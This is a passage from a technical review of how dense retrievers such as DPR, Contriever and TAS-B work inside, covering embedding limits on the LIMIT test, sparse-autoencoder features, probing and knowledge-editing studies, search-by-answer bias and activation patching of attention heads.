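Much of the result depends on the scoring formula. On five datasets, Nomic's features averaged 0.582 with BM25 and 0.381 with a plain dot product. The retriever itself never uses BM25, so Latent Terms is better evidence of what the retriever's token states contain than of how it ranks passages.

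### Why one vector fails on LIMIT

The largest gains came on LIMIT, a test that Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025) introduced in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*. It has 50,000 short passages, each listing what an invented person likes, and 1,000 questions of the form "who likes apples?", each with two correct passages. All the correct passages are about 46 of these people, and the questions cover nearly all of the 1,035 possible pairs.

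Weller and colleagues built the test around a limit on what vectors of a given size can do. Suppose a retriever must be able to return any set of k passages out of n, with every correct passage scoring at least 2γ above every wrong one. All vectors have length 1 and d dimensions. Then

C(n, k) ≤ (1 + 1/γ)^d

There are C(n, k) possible sets, and each needs its own question vector. The required gap in scores forces these vectors apart, and only a limited number of well-separated vectors fit into d dimensions.

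State-of-the-art single-vector models struggled to get even 20% of the correct passages into their top 100, while BM25 came close to a perfect score. On a small version with only the 46 relevant passages, the best single-vector model put fewer than 60% of the correct ones in the top two, while Gemini 2.5 Pro, reading all the passages and questions together, made no mistakes.

Vector size doesn't seem to be the main reason models struggle with LIMIT. For pairs from 46 passages with γ = 0.1, the formula requires only three dimensions. When Weller and colleagues adjusted the vectors directly, without an encoder or any text, 12 dimensions were enough, while the models they tested had between 1,024 and 4,096. More recently, *Is Dimensionality a Barrier for Retrieval Models?* (2026) argues that good retrieval doesn't require high dimension, and *Learning Query Encoders Can Be Hard* (2026) cites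 two studies that trace LIMIT's difficulty mainly to other causes, including failures of learning. The formula still matters for larger tasks, since with the same γ, returning any set of 1,000 passages out of a million would take at least 3,296 dimensions.

The problem is more likely that an encoder has to learn to pack dozens of unrelated likes into one vector so that a question about any of them will find it. Training on similar examples with different likes raised the share of correct passages in one model's top ten from near zero to only 2.8%. Training on the test questions worked, so the model could memorise particular items without learning the general skill. BM25 avoids this problem because every word has its own entry, so adding "apples" to a passage doesn't change the entry for "chess". But when Weller and colleagues replaced the listed items with synonyms in the small version, BM25's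 score fell by more than 89%, compared with 38.9% for the Qwen3 retriever.

With its usual scoring, Contriever found 5.3% of LIMIT's correct passages in its top 100. Latent Terms raised that to 73.0%, still short of BM25's 96.5%. Mixedbread's *Dense Retrievers Know More Than They Can Express*, a blog post from the company where three of the paper's authors work, concludes that the bottleneck is the scoring method and not what the model has learned. But Latent Terms both replaced the cosine with BM25 and worked from the token states before Contriever had merged them into one vector. The result therefore shows that the token states distinguish the individual likes, but not whether the stored vector preserves those distinctions.

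### Adding summaries, purposes and questions

A passage can be relevant for a reason it never states, and an autoencoder trained on passage vectors may have no clear feature for that reason. In *Xetrieval*, Cai, Bai and colleagues (2026) tried to make such reasons explicit. They had the language model DeepSeek-V3 write a summary, a description of purpose, and a set of questions and answers for each of 11,796 documents. They encoded these texts with the retriever e5-large and trained three small networks to predict the resulting vectors from the original document's vector.

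Xetrieval therefore needs no written summary for a new passage. The small networks turn the passage's vector into three more, called elicited views, and one autoencoder breaks all four into features. Xetrieval explains a score by listing the features that are active in both the question and at least one of the four vectors.

In one example, a question about Marx's account of profit retrieved a passage on how employers extract surplus value from workers. An ordinary autoencoder found two shared features, "Economic theory explanations with conceptual frameworks" and "Detailed explanations of concepts". Xetrieval found "Capitalist employment and wage labor", "Surplus value and capitalist profit" and "Prices, wages, and income distribution". Xetrieval's features are much more informative, but only the first was active in the passage's own vector, and the other two appeared only in the elicited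 views.

Cai and colleagues tested whether such features matter to the original score by editing the original passage vector. For a set S of features, let Π_S be the operation that keeps only the part of a vector lying along their directions. Then

erasure: p − Π_S(p − b)

retention: b + Π_S(p − b)

Here p is the passage's vector and b is the autoencoder's starting point. Each edited vector was rescaled to length 1 and compared with the question's unchanged vector. On all seven datasets, erasing Xetrieval's features lowered the similarity, and by more on average than erasing the same number of features from an ordinary autoencoder. Retaining only Xetrieval's features raised the similarity. Erasing features that were active in the passage but not shared with the question also raised it, while retaining only those features lowered it.

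The test can detect a feature that the autoencoder marks as inactive, because a strength of zero doesn't mean that the vector has no component in that direction. But the test is biased towards success, since every feature in S is active in the question. For example, the question vector (1, 2) and passage A's vector (3, 1) have a cosine of 0.71. If b is zero and the chosen feature has the same direction as the question vector, erasure brings the cosine to 0 and retention brings it to 1. The same would happen with passages B and C, whatever they were about.

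The comparison with an ordinary autoencoder reduces this problem, because the autoencoder's features are also active in the question. Some of the problem remains, because Xetrieval usually has more shared features to choose from and keeps those with the highest joint activity. A better control would use features that are active in the question but in none of the passage's four vectors.

The small networks receive only the Marx passage's vector, so anything they add comes from their weights, which hold associations learned from other documents. "Surplus value" can therefore be a sound inference from the vector without being part of what the retriever matched.

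Another of the paper's results suggests that this happens. Cai and colleagues measured the question's similarity to the three elicited views and added it to the original score, which raised e5-large's average over the seven datasets from 61.5 to 64.2 out of 100. The views must therefore supply matches that the original score missed. This helps search but makes it harder to use the views to explain that score.

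### How much depends on the autoencoder

Language models produced every description so far by looking for a pattern in the texts that most activate a feature, but they can find patterns in many collections of text. To measure the extent of this problem, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, trained autoencoders on the hidden states of two language models and compared them with versions in which some parts stayed random. In the mildest version, each direction had to stay close to its random starting value.

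A language model then used each feature's description to predict which texts would activate it. The predictions were 90% accurate for fully trained autoencoders and 87% for the least randomised version. The two scored 0.72 and 0.73 on a test of editing facts in the model. A good description therefore shows that a feature responds to something recognisable, but not that training identified a unit the network uses.

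In artificial data with 3,200 known features, some much more common than others, three of four autoencoder designs recovered only 7 to 9% of the features, almost all of them common. These three included BatchTopK, which Park and colleagues used. The fourth design, plain TopK, which Latent Terms and Xetrieval use, recovered 43%. Rare features matter in retrieval because a question often depends on an unusual name.

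Korznikov and colleagues did not study retrievers, and the retrieval papers only partly address their challenge. Cai and colleagues compared Xetrieval with an untrained autoencoder, whose descriptions predicted activity less accurately. An untrained autoencoder is a weaker baseline than the partly trained ones that nearly matched fully trained autoencoders in language models. Clavié and colleagues tried other autoencoder designs and averaged over five training runs, but they did not test random features.

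The training text also matters. Park and colleagues applied their MS MARCO autoencoder to a collection of COVID-19 research and kept 89% of SimLM's MRR@10 with 128 features. *Explanations that Transfer* (2026) makes such transfer a main question for medical retrieval and tests its features on five collections not used to train them.

Some feature descriptions are bad. *Interpret and Control Dense Retrieval with Sparse Latent Features* (Kang, Wang and Xiong, 2024) lists a feature that is active for "best wr in nfl history" but is described as "wildcard, subsequences, activation, neuron", which seems to describe the labelling procedure instead of football. A passage about divorce lawyers activated a feature described as "tennis, courts, wimbledon, justices, decisions", apparently because both sports and law have courts.

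### What steering adds

Researchers can check a feature's description by changing the feature and seeing which passages move up in the ranking. Kang and colleagues did this with an autoencoder for BGE, another dense retriever. They added a loss term that favors preserving the original match between questions and passages. This raised the MRR of searching directly on the features from 0.276 to 0.331, compared with 0.361 for BGE's own vectors.

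They then took questions with two kinds of answer, such as "What is the primary focus of a university education?" Strengthening a feature described as employment and salaries raised the number of job-related passages in the top five from two to three. Strengthening one described as growth and learning raised the number about learning from three to five. But with another retriever and a question about successful rehabilitation, strengthening a feature for energy and healing left the number of related passages at zero.

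The arithmetic shows what such an experiment can establish. Adding a direction d to the question's vector with strength α changes a passage's score to

(q + αd) · p = q · p + α(d · p)

Passages whose vectors point along d move up in the ranking. If those passages are about jobs, that is stronger evidence that the description of d is accurate than a language model's summary is. But they would move up even if d had played no part in the original ranking. Kang and colleagues call the link between features and retrieval results correlational.

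To steer retrieval across whole tasks, Cai and colleagues used 30% of a dataset's questions to find features that relevant question-passage pairs shared more often than irrelevant pairs, then changed those features' strengths for the other 70%. Weakening the features hurt retrieval on most of the seven datasets, while strengthening them maintained or improved it. Strengthening the same number of other features made results worse. A collection of short, varied tweets was the exception. The features therefore carry information that is useful for ranking passages for new questions, but the baseline search used rebuilt vectors, not the retriever's original ones.

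A more direct test would be to remove a feature from the original vectors and rank the passages again, as Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues did for gender in Contriever. Cai and colleagues' erasure experiment comes closest to this, but it measured changes in similarity for individual pairs, not whether any passage changed rank.

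## Which facts the retriever's weights hold

A retriever doesn't have to answer the question, so it may not need to know any facts. For "Where was Arve Furset born?", BM25 can look for a passage that contains "Arve Furset" and "born". A question about the bad guy in *The Lord of the Rings* is harder, because the retriever has to connect "bad guy" with Sauron.

Storing the answer in its weights could also help a retriever find correct passages. These passages contain the answer, so a question vector that points towards the answer will tend to score them higher. DPR's vector for the Supreme Court question seems to work this way, since its vocabulary projection included "nine".

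Reichman and Heck (2024) concluded in *Dense Passage Retrieval* that a retriever appears able to find only facts that its underlying model already stores. If so, dense retrieval would have a serious limitation, because people most want retrieval for facts the model doesn't store.

### Trouble with rare names

The problem first became clear on EntityQuestions, the set of simple questions on which Ram and colleagues later tested their repair. Sciavolino, Zhong and colleagues built it for *Simple Entity-Centric Questions Challenge Dense Retrievers* (2021), using fixed templates to turn facts from Wikidata, a public database, into questions about 24 relations, such as birthplace and spouse. DPR's top-20 accuracy was about 22 points below BM25's overall, and the gap was much wider for some relations. On questions asking who someone's child is, DPR scored 19.2% and BM25 85.0%.

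DPR did well on questions about the most common people, places and things but quickly got worse on rarer ones, while BM25 was less sensitive to how common they were. DPR also generally did better on names that had appeared in its training questions. Exposure to a name therefore helps, but this could be because the encoder lacks facts about rarely mentioned people or because it fails to keep rare names distinct in its vectors, as in the "token amnesia" described earlier.

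### What probes find before and after retrieval training

Reichman and Heck compared BERT before and after DPR's retrieval training. They trained a linear probe to pick the correct passage for a question from Natural Questions, given the vectors of the question, the correct passage and one to four hard negatives. They reasoned that a hard negative usually differs from the correct passage in only one or two key facts, so if the probe picks correctly, the model's vectors probably encode which facts matter.

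| Passages to choose from | Guessing | BERT, last layer | DPR, last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.84 | 0.82 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 0.73 | 0.71 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.66 | 0.63 |
| 5 | 0.20 | 0.61 | 0.56 |

DPR scored slightly higher than BERT in some earlier layers, such as 0.58 against 0.54 in layer 8 with five passages. Reichman and Heck concluded that BERT could already distinguish relevant passages from irrelevant ones, and that retrieval training did little to improve this.

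BERT still retrieves passages poorly. When Reichman and Heck had it search 21 million Wikipedia passages for the bad guy in *The Lord of the Rings*, its top five results came from articles such as "The Sword of Shannara" and "Eye of Ra". DPR's came from the articles on Saruman, Sauron, Morgoth and Legolas. Before retrieval training, the dot products of BERT's vectors reflect little of whatever the probe detects in them.

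There is also reason to doubt that the probe detects knowledge of facts. Yao, Wang and Zuccon (2025), in *Pre-training vs. Fine-tuning*, tried to reproduce the experiment without the original code. Reichman and Heck had not reported where their hard negatives came from, how they built the probe or what settings they used to train it. Yao and colleagues joined the question's vector and the passages' vectors end to end and fed them to a linear layer, which gives each position i a score:

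uᵢ = aᵢ · q + Σⱼ bᵢⱼ · pⱼ + cᵢ

Here q is the question's vector, pⱼ is the vector of the passage in position j, and a, b and c are learned in training. The formula never multiplies q by pⱼ, so the question can change which position the probe favours but not which passage. If the correct passage is equally likely to be in any position, the probe can learn only what correct passages look like in general.

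Yang and Seo's classifier used such general signs to discard most of Wikipedia without being given a question. Reichman and Heck also describe their probe as linear, and if they joined the vectors in the same way, an accuracy of 0.84 is weak evidence that BERT's weights hold the facts the questions ask about.

Yao and colleagues got accuracies 10 to 15% lower but saw much the same pattern on both Natural Questions and MS MARCO, with DPR doing no better than BERT. They also found that DPR's passage encoder often did worse than its question encoder, whereas Reichman and Heck had reported identical results for the two.

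Results differed for other retrievers. The gap between Contriever and BERT was smaller. RepLlama, a retriever built on the language model Llama 2, was 18 to 22% more accurate than Llama 2 in the deeper layers. Retrieval training can therefore make correct passages easier to pick out, though it didn't in DPR.

### Counting active neurons

If retrieval training doesn't add knowledge to BERT, it must improve search in some other way. Reichman and Heck looked for the change in the feed-forward layers. They estimated how much each neuron contributes to the model's output:

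Attr(wᵢ) = wᵢ ∫₀¹ ∂P(αwᵢ)/∂wᵢ dα

In this formula, wᵢ is the neuron's weight, P is the output, and α scales the weight from zero to its full value. The integral adds up the small changes in P as α increases. If P is 0.2 when the weight is zero and 0.5 when it is at full value, the attribution is 0.3.

Reichman and Heck then counted the neurons whose attribution was at least 10% of the largest one. Over eight example questions, the count ranged from 38 to 220 in BERT and from 287 to 1,522 in DPR. For the question about the bad guy, it was 100 in BERT and 533 in DPR. The increase came in the first half of each feed-forward layer, which holds the "keys" in the key-value description, and not in the second half, which holds the "values". Reichman and Heck call this decentralisation and think DPR has more keys to the same stored knowledge, so differently worded questions can reach it.

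The counts are hard to interpret because the threshold depends on the largest attribution. Suppose the threshold is 10% of the largest attribution, and four neurons have attributions of 100, 9, 8 and 7. Only the first neuron passes. If its attribution falls to 60, the threshold falls to 6 and all four pass, although the other three haven't changed. Reichman and Heck tried cut-offs from 0.5% to 30%, but all were relative to the largest attribution. A higher count also didn't guarantee a better search. DPR's top passage lacked the answer to a question about the Robinson map projection, which had 1,323 active neurons, but contained the answer to a question about Mozart's first composition, which had 364.

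Yao and colleagues found the same increase in DPR's question encoder on both datasets. The passage encoder also had more active keys, but its values differed, with higher attributions in the later layers. In Contriever and RepLlama, retrieval training reduced the number of active neurons in the first half of the feed-forward layers. Both are effective retrievers, so retrieval doesn't require decentralisation.

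Reichman and Heck did not specify which output P stands for, so Yao and colleagues chose to measure changes in the text's vector. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that neuron attribution may not be a reliable way to study dense retrieval. Researchers also dispute how well such methods locate facts in language models.

### Removing facts before retrieval training

Reichman and Heck's third experiment intervened on BERT by trying to remove facts before retrieval training and checking whether the training brought them back.

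Reichman and Heck randomly chose 284 questions that both DPR and the BERT probes had matched with the right passage. GPT-4 turned each question and answer into a true sentence and then wrote a false version. Three editing methods overwrote the true fact in BERT with the false one. TransformerPatch adds a parameter to the last layer for each fact, while MEND and MALMEN train a second network to compute the changes to BERT's weights. Reichman and Heck counted a fact as removed if the probe could no longer pick the correct passage. They then compared these removals with what was missing after DPR training.

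After retrieval training, 87% of the facts removed with TransformerPatch were still absent, compared with 81% for MALMEN and 100% for MEND. Reichman and Heck concluded that DPR training makes existing knowledge easier to retrieve but doesn't add any. They also concluded that retrieval seems to falter when the model lacks the relevant fact or the facts associated with it.

This conclusion assumes that a failed probe means a missing fact. With five passages, the probe was wrong 39% of the time on unedited BERT, from which nothing had been removed. The probe had answered the 284 questions correctly before the edits, but any disturbance of BERT's vectors could change that. If the probe responds mainly to what correct passages look like in general, its failure might be unrelated to the edited fact. Editing a model to give a false answer also differs from removing the answer, because the false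 answer could draw the model towards the wrong passages.

Editing can cause this kind of disturbance. Tan, Zhang and Fu (2023) introduced the editing method MALMEN in *Massive Editing for Large Language Model via Meta Learning*. They made 512 edits to BERT at once and then tested it on unrelated claims that it had to judge true or false. BERT gave the desired answer for 89.5% of these claims after editing with MALMEN, but only 72.9% when they added up the changes for separate facts, as MEND does. Guessing would score about 50%.

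Reichman and Heck don't report how BERT performed on facts they didn't edit, how many of the 284 facts each method removed, or whether they made all the edits at once. Without those details, we can't rule out that general damage to the model accounts for much of the result. They could have tested this by editing 284 unrelated facts, giving the model the same retrieval training, and testing it on the original questions. If the model still failed on those questions, the missing facts would not explain the failure.

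It is also surprising that the removals lasted. Cheng, Youssef and colleagues (2025), in *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Edits?*, edited language models and then trained them on other tasks. With 1,000 MEND edits to Llama 2, the success rate fell from 71% to 53% after the further training. *Retention analysis of edited knowledge after fine-tuning* (2025) also reports that edited facts survive further training less well than facts learned in pretraining. If MEND's edits to BERT were equally fragile, some of the 284 facts might have come back. None did, which lasting damage would help explain. The comparison is imperfect because Cheng and colleagues measured whether the new answer survived, and an edit can wear off without restoring the old answer.

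A different test suggests that training a model to judge relevance does change the facts it stores. In *BERTnesia*, Wallat, Singh and Anand (2021) had BERT complete sentences such as "The capital of Germany is [blank]". They trained a separate output layer for each of BERT's 12 layers, because some facts can be read only from earlier layers. For example, layer 10 gave the right birthplace for Rocky Balboa, but the last layer didn't.

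Wallat and colleagues then tested a copy of BERT trained as a reranker on MS MARCO. On average, it could no longer complete about 35% of the facts that the original BERT could, but it could complete new ones equal in number to 16.5% of the original's total. Some of these changes may come from the newly trained output layers, and results for a reranker may not apply to dense retrievers. Still, the gains weaken the assumption that relevance training only rearranges what BERT already stores.

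### Finding a passage without knowing the fact

Sciavolino and colleagues had already found evidence against a strict limit. They trained DPR further on up to 8,000 facts of one type, such as birthplaces, and tested it on facts of the same type that shared no words with the training facts. Top-20 accuracy on birthplaces rose from 25.4% to 73.9%, close to BM25's 75.3%.

The test names were new to this training but not necessarily to BERT, which had learned from English Wikipedia. However, BERT seems to retain few facts of this kind. In Wallat and colleagues' tests, its last layer correctly completed only about 10% of sentences about people's birthplaces, birth dates and places of death. The two experiments used different sets of facts, but the gap between their results is so large that DPR probably found many birthplace passages without having the birthplace in its weights.

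DPR seems to have learned to tell people apart. Training only the passage encoder brought accuracy to 72.8%, while training only the question encoder brought it to 45.4%. Before training, the vectors of birthplace passages were so close together that it was hard to single one out with any question vector. Afterwards they were more spread out. The training also lowered accuracy on Natural Questions from 80.1% to 62.8%.

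Yamada, Ri and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Injection of Entity Knowledge into Dense Retrievers*, gave DPR extra information about names. Their program recognises names in a text, looks up a vector for each one and combines these with DPR's own vector. They made the name vectors by running BERT on Wikipedia passages that mention the person or thing. Adding the name vectors raised accuracy on EntityQuestions from 56.8% to 69.4%.

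Random name vectors also worked fairly well, reaching 64.9% in a single training run. A random vector contains no facts about a person, but it identifies the name because the program adds the same vector whenever that name appears in a question or a passage. About two thirds of the improvement therefore seems to come from identifying the name, and the remaining third from what BERT's vectors add about the person.

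Teaching a dense model to match words has a similar effect. *Salient Phrase Aware Dense Retrieval* (2021) reports 68.4% on EntityQuestions for a dense model trained to imitate a word-matching retriever, compared with 56.6% for DPR. Some newer dense retrievers do well without such additions. Yamada and colleagues measured 72.4% for e5-base and 71.0% for bge-base, about the same as BM25's 71.2%.

But even recent retrievers miss some related texts when the connection is less direct. *With Argus Eyes* (Taghavi, Modarressi and colleagues, 2026) tested pairs of articles whose subjects are linked in Wikidata, such as a church and Romanesque architecture. The first paragraph of one article was the query, and the retriever ranked the other article's first paragraph among 800 candidates, nearly all of them unrelated. Contriever put the linked article in the top 50 only about 11% of the time on average,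 compared with about 6% for random ranking. ReasonIR, a newer retriever, did much better but still consistently missed some articles.

These failures are partly predictable. For each of eight retrievers, including Qwen3-Embedding, Taghavi and colleagues trained a small model to predict how often the retriever would find an article from the article's vector alone. The predictions correlated with the measured rates at 0.64 to 0.78, so an engineer can identify likely misses before building an index. The passage can also supply background that the retriever's weights lack. Adding background text from Wikipedia to passages that mention high-risk names raised a standard ranking score by an average of 4.5 points out of 100 on three sets of retrieval tests.

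### Searching by the expected answer

The facts in a retriever's weights may still affect the ranking even if they don't limit it. Avigad, Ravfogel and Goldberg (2026), in *Search-by-Answer Bias in Retrieval Models*, tested whether retrievers favour passages containing the answer they would have predicted.

One of their questions asks for Mukul Roy's country of citizenship. The expected answer is India, and the alternative, drawn from the answers to other citizenship questions, is Bulgaria. To measure how strongly a retriever favours India, Avigad and colleagues gave it the unfinished sentence "Mukul Roy is a citizen of" and restored the original model's output layer, much as Ram and colleagues had done:

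x = log P(India) − log P(Bulgaria)

If the probabilities were 0.60 and 0.01, x would be about 4.1. They kept only examples in which x was positive and both answers were single tokens, and sampled 1,000 of them for each retriever. They then gave each retriever two comparisons:

- **Same relation:** "Mukul Roy has citizenship in India" against "Mukul Roy has citizenship in Bulgaria".
- **Wrong relation:** "Mukul Roy died in India" against "Mukul Roy has citizenship in Bulgaria".

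In the first comparison, both passages address the question, so a retriever that ignored the answer would choose India about half the time. In the second, only the Bulgaria passage is about citizenship, so a retriever that matched the relation in the question would never choose India.

| Retriever | Chose the expected answer, same relation | Chose the expected answer, wrong relation |
|---|---|---|
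| DPR | 62.5% | 36.6% |
| Spider | 66.9% | 40.6% |
| Spider-NQ | 75.0% | 42.5% |
| Spider-Trivia | 75.5% | 39.8% |
| Contriever | 72.3% | 38.2% |
| E5-large | 91.5% | 56.5% |
| Qwen3-Embedding-4B | 90.9% | 46.1% |
| Qwen3-Embedding-8B | 94.6% | 65.0% |

The preference was stronger for answers that the model predicted more confidently. For all eight retrievers, x correlated with the expected answer's advantage in retrieval score, with coefficients of 0.21 to 0.52 in the first comparison and 0.13 to 0.30 in the second. In the half of the examples with the highest x, Qwen3-Embedding-8B chose the wrong-relation passage 75% of the time.

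The size of the effect in the second comparison depends partly on how different the two relations are. DPR selected the wrong-relation passage every time for questions about manufacturers, where that passage might give the product's owner, but only 6.2% of the time for questions about birthplaces, where it might give a place of death. These differences don't explain the whole pattern, because the correlation was still positive in 75 of 91 cases when Avigad and colleagues looked at one relation and one retriever at a time.

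The preference seems to come largely from pretraining. Avigad and colleagues recomputed x with the models as they were before retrieval training and compared it with the finished retrievers' scores. The correlations all stayed positive, and DPR's barely changed, at 0.22 instead of 0.21. This supports part of Reichman and Heck's view, since what a model learned in pretraining still influences what it retrieves. But that knowledge doesn't limit what the model can retrieve, because DPR still ranked the alternative answer higher in 37.5% of the same-relation comparisons.

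A high value of x doesn't prove that the model has stored the particular fact. Wallat and colleagues cite earlier work showing that BERT tends to predict French citizenship for people with French-sounding names, and a model might guess India from Mukul Roy's name in the same way. For retrieval, a confident guess could have the same effect as a stored fact. The evidence is also correlational, because Avigad and colleagues did not test whether changing a retriever's predictions would change its ranking.

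Avigad and colleagues mainly tested short artificial sentences, but they found a similar preference in ordinary passages using QAMPARI, a set of questions with several correct answers each. For each question, they compared a correct answer among the model's top five predictions with other correct answers that the model ranked below 20th. All the retrievers they tested tended to rank passages supporting the top-five answer higher. A retriever can therefore push passages with valid answers down the list, or off it, simply because its underlying model was less likely to predict those answers. They warn that the same preference can lead retrievers to favor outdated answers when facts change.

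## How a dense retriever decides which passages score highest

When DPR searches Wikipedia, the dot product of two vectors determines which 20 of 21 million passages the reader receives. Avigad and colleagues found that the answer the retriever's underlying model predicts influences this score somewhat. Simpler things also affect it, such as how often and where the question's words occur in the passage, and how long the passage is.

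### Following a repeated word through the network

BM25 scores a passage higher the more often a question word occurs in it. In *Axiomatic Causal Interventions for Reverse Engineering Relevance Computation in Neural Retrieval Models*, Chen, Merullo and Eickhoff (2024) investigated whether a dense retriever does the same, and which components are responsible. They studied TAS-B, a small retriever with six layers of 12 attention heads each, with layers and heads numbered from zero. Like DPR, TAS-B encodes questions and passages separately and takes each text's vector from the CLS token, a marker at the start of the text.

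They built pairs of passages that differ by one word. For the question "average snowfall nyc", one version of a passage about New York's snowfall ends with an extra "snowfall". The other version, the baseline, ends with an extra "a", so the two have the same length. Chen and colleagues ran TAS-B on the baseline and recorded its score, then ran it on the version with the extra question word (the perturbed version) and saved all the internal values. Finally, they ran the baseline again but replaced one internal value with the saved one. As in the earlier example of patching, they measured what share of the difference in score the copied value restores:

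patching effect = (patched − baseline) / (perturbed − baseline)

If the baseline scores 70, the perturbed version 74 and the patched run 73, the effect is (73 − 70) / (74 − 70) = 0.75.

Chen and colleagues started with about 6,800 questions from MS MARCO, edited the top 100 passages for each, and kept the 100 questions whose scores changed most. This selection gives a clear signal, but the results come from questions that are unusually sensitive to an added word.

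Copying the hidden state at one token at a time had a large effect in the early layers when the token was the added word or an existing occurrence of the same word. The effect stayed at these tokens until layers 4 and 5, where it moved to the CLS token. That move is expected because TAS-B computes the score from the CLS token alone, so the earlier effect at the repeated word is more informative.

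Four of the 72 attention heads stood out: 0.9 (layer 0, head 9), 1.6, 2.3 and 3.8. Chen and colleagues patched heads one at a time, and copying the output of any one of these four recovered at least the whole increase in score, so the effects are not shares of a total. Ablating the four heads also made performance significantly worse.

In heads 0.9 and 1.6, the added word attends mostly to other occurrences of the same word. Heads 2.3 and 3.8 lack this pattern, and no single type of token accounts for most of their effect. Chen and colleagues suggest that the early heads detect repetition and the later ones combine it with other signs of relevance, but they did not test whether the later heads use the early heads' output.

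All four heads had a large effect on the top 10% of each question's passages and almost none on the bottom 10%. Repetition therefore seems to amplify relevance that TAS-B has detected in some other way. BM25, by contrast, gives an extra "snowfall" the same credit in any two equally long passages where the word appears equally often, whatever else they contain.

### What later tests changed

Cile van Marken and Roxana Petcu repeated the experiment for *Reproducing and Extending Causal Insights Into Term Frequency Computation in Neural Rankers* and found that the original code had put the filler word in the wrong place. After they corrected this, head 3.8 no longer stood out, and the added word mattered more than its earlier occurrences. When they added the word at the start of the passage instead of the end, the three remaining heads had negative effects.

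Savolainen, Amjad and Petcu (2025), in *Interpreting Multilingual and Document-Length Sensitive Relevance Computations in Neural Retrieval Models*, found the same four heads as Chen and colleagues when they used the original pairs. But with the repeated word at the start, all the heads' effects were close to zero, and three of the four had the lowest values. The role of these heads therefore depends on where the repetition occurs, so they don't count words in general.

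Chen and colleagues also tried removing a question word instead of adding one, and found no important heads. Van Marken and Petcu found that only about 10% of the passages contained the word to be removed. In the other pairs, the two versions of the passage were identical, so the formula's denominator was zero.

They then tested whether each repetition of a question word adds less to the score than the one before, as in BM25. They added the word one to ten times and compared each score with the score after one more copy. The extra copy lowered the score in about 8% of pairs when one copy had already been added, and in 39% when ten had. BM25 never lowers a score for an extra occurrence if the length stays the same. In the pairs where the score rose, the effects of heads 0.9, 1.0, 1.6 and 1.9 grew more and more slowly over the first five copies. TAS-B therefore resembles BM25 only some of the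 time. A passage that ends with the same word ten times is also unlike anything in TAS-B's training data.

Such reversals can also give the formula's result a misleading sign. Suppose an added word lowers the score from 70 to 69, and a patch raises it to 71. The effect is (71 − 70) / (69 − 70) = −1, although the patch raised the score. Savolainen and colleagues got mixtures of positive and negative values that were hard to interpret when their passages did not consistently follow the expected rule.

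They also tested TAS-B on Spanish and Chinese versions of MS MARCO. The signal again moved from the repeated word to the CLS token, but no head had a large effect, perhaps because TAS-B learned mainly from English. To study length, they doubled the size of each passage by adding "guantanamo", a word that appeared in none of the questions or passages, and compared the results with those for passages padded with tokens the network ignores. Only the CLS token carried the effect. When the extra words were at the end, almost every head contributed a little.

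*MechIR* (Parry, Chen and colleagues, 2025) introduces a program of the same name for patching retrievers and rerankers that can be used to study other models in the same way. In the paper's demonstration, no single head in a dense retriever responded strongly to an added question word, but several heads in a reranker did. The researchers drew their texts from a standard test collection and did not select the questions most sensitive to added words, which may be one reason they found no equivalent of TAS-B's four heads.

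*A Mechanistic Analysis of Gender Sensitivity in Dense Retrieval Models* adds path patching to MechIR. Ordinary patching lets a copied value affect every later component, while path patching sends it only to a chosen one. Path patching could also test whether TAS-B's early heads pass information to its later ones.

### Which properties affect the ranking

Wallat, Hinrichs and Anand (2024), in *Causal Probing for Dual Encoders*, started from properties that a retriever might use, whereas patching starts from a particular edit to a passage. They tested whether the retriever's hidden states contain these properties and whether removing them harms the ranking. They used TCT-ColBERT, a 12-layer retriever that, like DPR, compares one question vector with one passage vector.

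For a property with numerical values, they removed information with a projection:

v = Xᵀy

P = I − vvᵀ / ‖v‖²

Each row of X is a vector from the retriever, and y lists the property's value for each vector. v is the direction along which the vectors and the property vary together. Multiplying a vector by P removes the part along v and leaves the rest unchanged. For example, if v points along (1, 0), the vector (3, 1) becomes (0, 1). For categorical properties, such as question type, an iterative procedure finds one or more directions to remove.

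Wallat and colleagues removed each property from one layer at a time, let the remaining layers run normally, and measured the quality of the resulting rankings.

| Property | Layer where a probe detected it best | Layer where removal hurt ranking most |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 score of the question and passage | 9 | 9 |
| Importance of a word for finding relevant passages | 7 | 9 |
| Type of question, such as one asking for a place or a number | 10 | 10 |
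| Names of people, places and things | 4 | Nearly all layers mattered |
| Similarity in meaning between question and passage | 8 | No substantial effect |
| Which words refer to the same thing | 4 | No substantial effect |

A probe could detect all six properties, but the ranking seemed to depend on only four. Removing most of the properties from the last layer did little harm, perhaps because the network had already combined the information into another form.

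Removing similarity in meaning had no substantial effect, which is surprising because the main advantage of dense retrieval is matching different words with similar meanings. Wallat and colleagues conclude that TCT-ColBERT seems to rely more on matching words than on matching meanings, but the design of their test makes this doubtful. To probe a property of a question-passage pair, they averaged the question's vector and the passage's vector and gave the result to a linear probe. Like the linear probe in Yao and colleagues' study of DPR, this one never multiplies the two vectors together, so it can learn which questions and passages tend to have high similarity scores, but not whether a particular question matches a particular passage. The projection removes only this linear information, so the retriever could still match meanings afterwards. The same objection applies to the BM25 result.

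The results for names, question types and important words are more convincing because each can be labelled without averaging a question with a passage. However, erasing the information about names meant removing eight directions, and the ranking experiment compared the altered retriever only with the original, not with one missing eight random directions. Removing random directions barely affected the probes, but it could still harm the ranking.

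### How much each encoder contributes

A dense retriever's score depends equally on the question's vector and the passage's vector, but the encoders that produce them may not be equally important. Li, Ma and Lin (2022), in *An Encoder Attribution Analysis for Dense Passage Retriever in Open-Domain Question Answering*, tested this by mixing encoders from different versions of DPR. They trained DPR separately on five sets of questions, then paired each question encoder with all five passage encoders. A question encoder's contribution is its average accuracy over the five pairings:

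contribution of E_Q = (1/5) Σᵢ accuracy(E_Q, E_Pᵢ)

They measured each passage encoder's contribution in the same way, by pairing it with all five question encoders. On all five datasets, accuracy stayed higher when they kept the matching passage encoder and varied the question encoder than when they did the reverse.

The DPR model trained on Natural Questions has a top-20 accuracy of 79.8% on that dataset. Replacing its passage encoder with one trained on SQuAD lowers accuracy to 63.3%, and replacing both encoders lowers it to 56.6%.

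Li and colleagues think the passage encoder matters more than the question encoder because it has to arrange 21 million passages, while the sets of questions are much smaller. Their result fits Sciavolino and colleagues' experiment on birthplaces, where training only the passage encoder helped much more than training only the question encoder. It also means that much of what determines a ranking is already in the index before anyone asks a question, so correcting a fault in the passage encoder requires recomputing the whole index.

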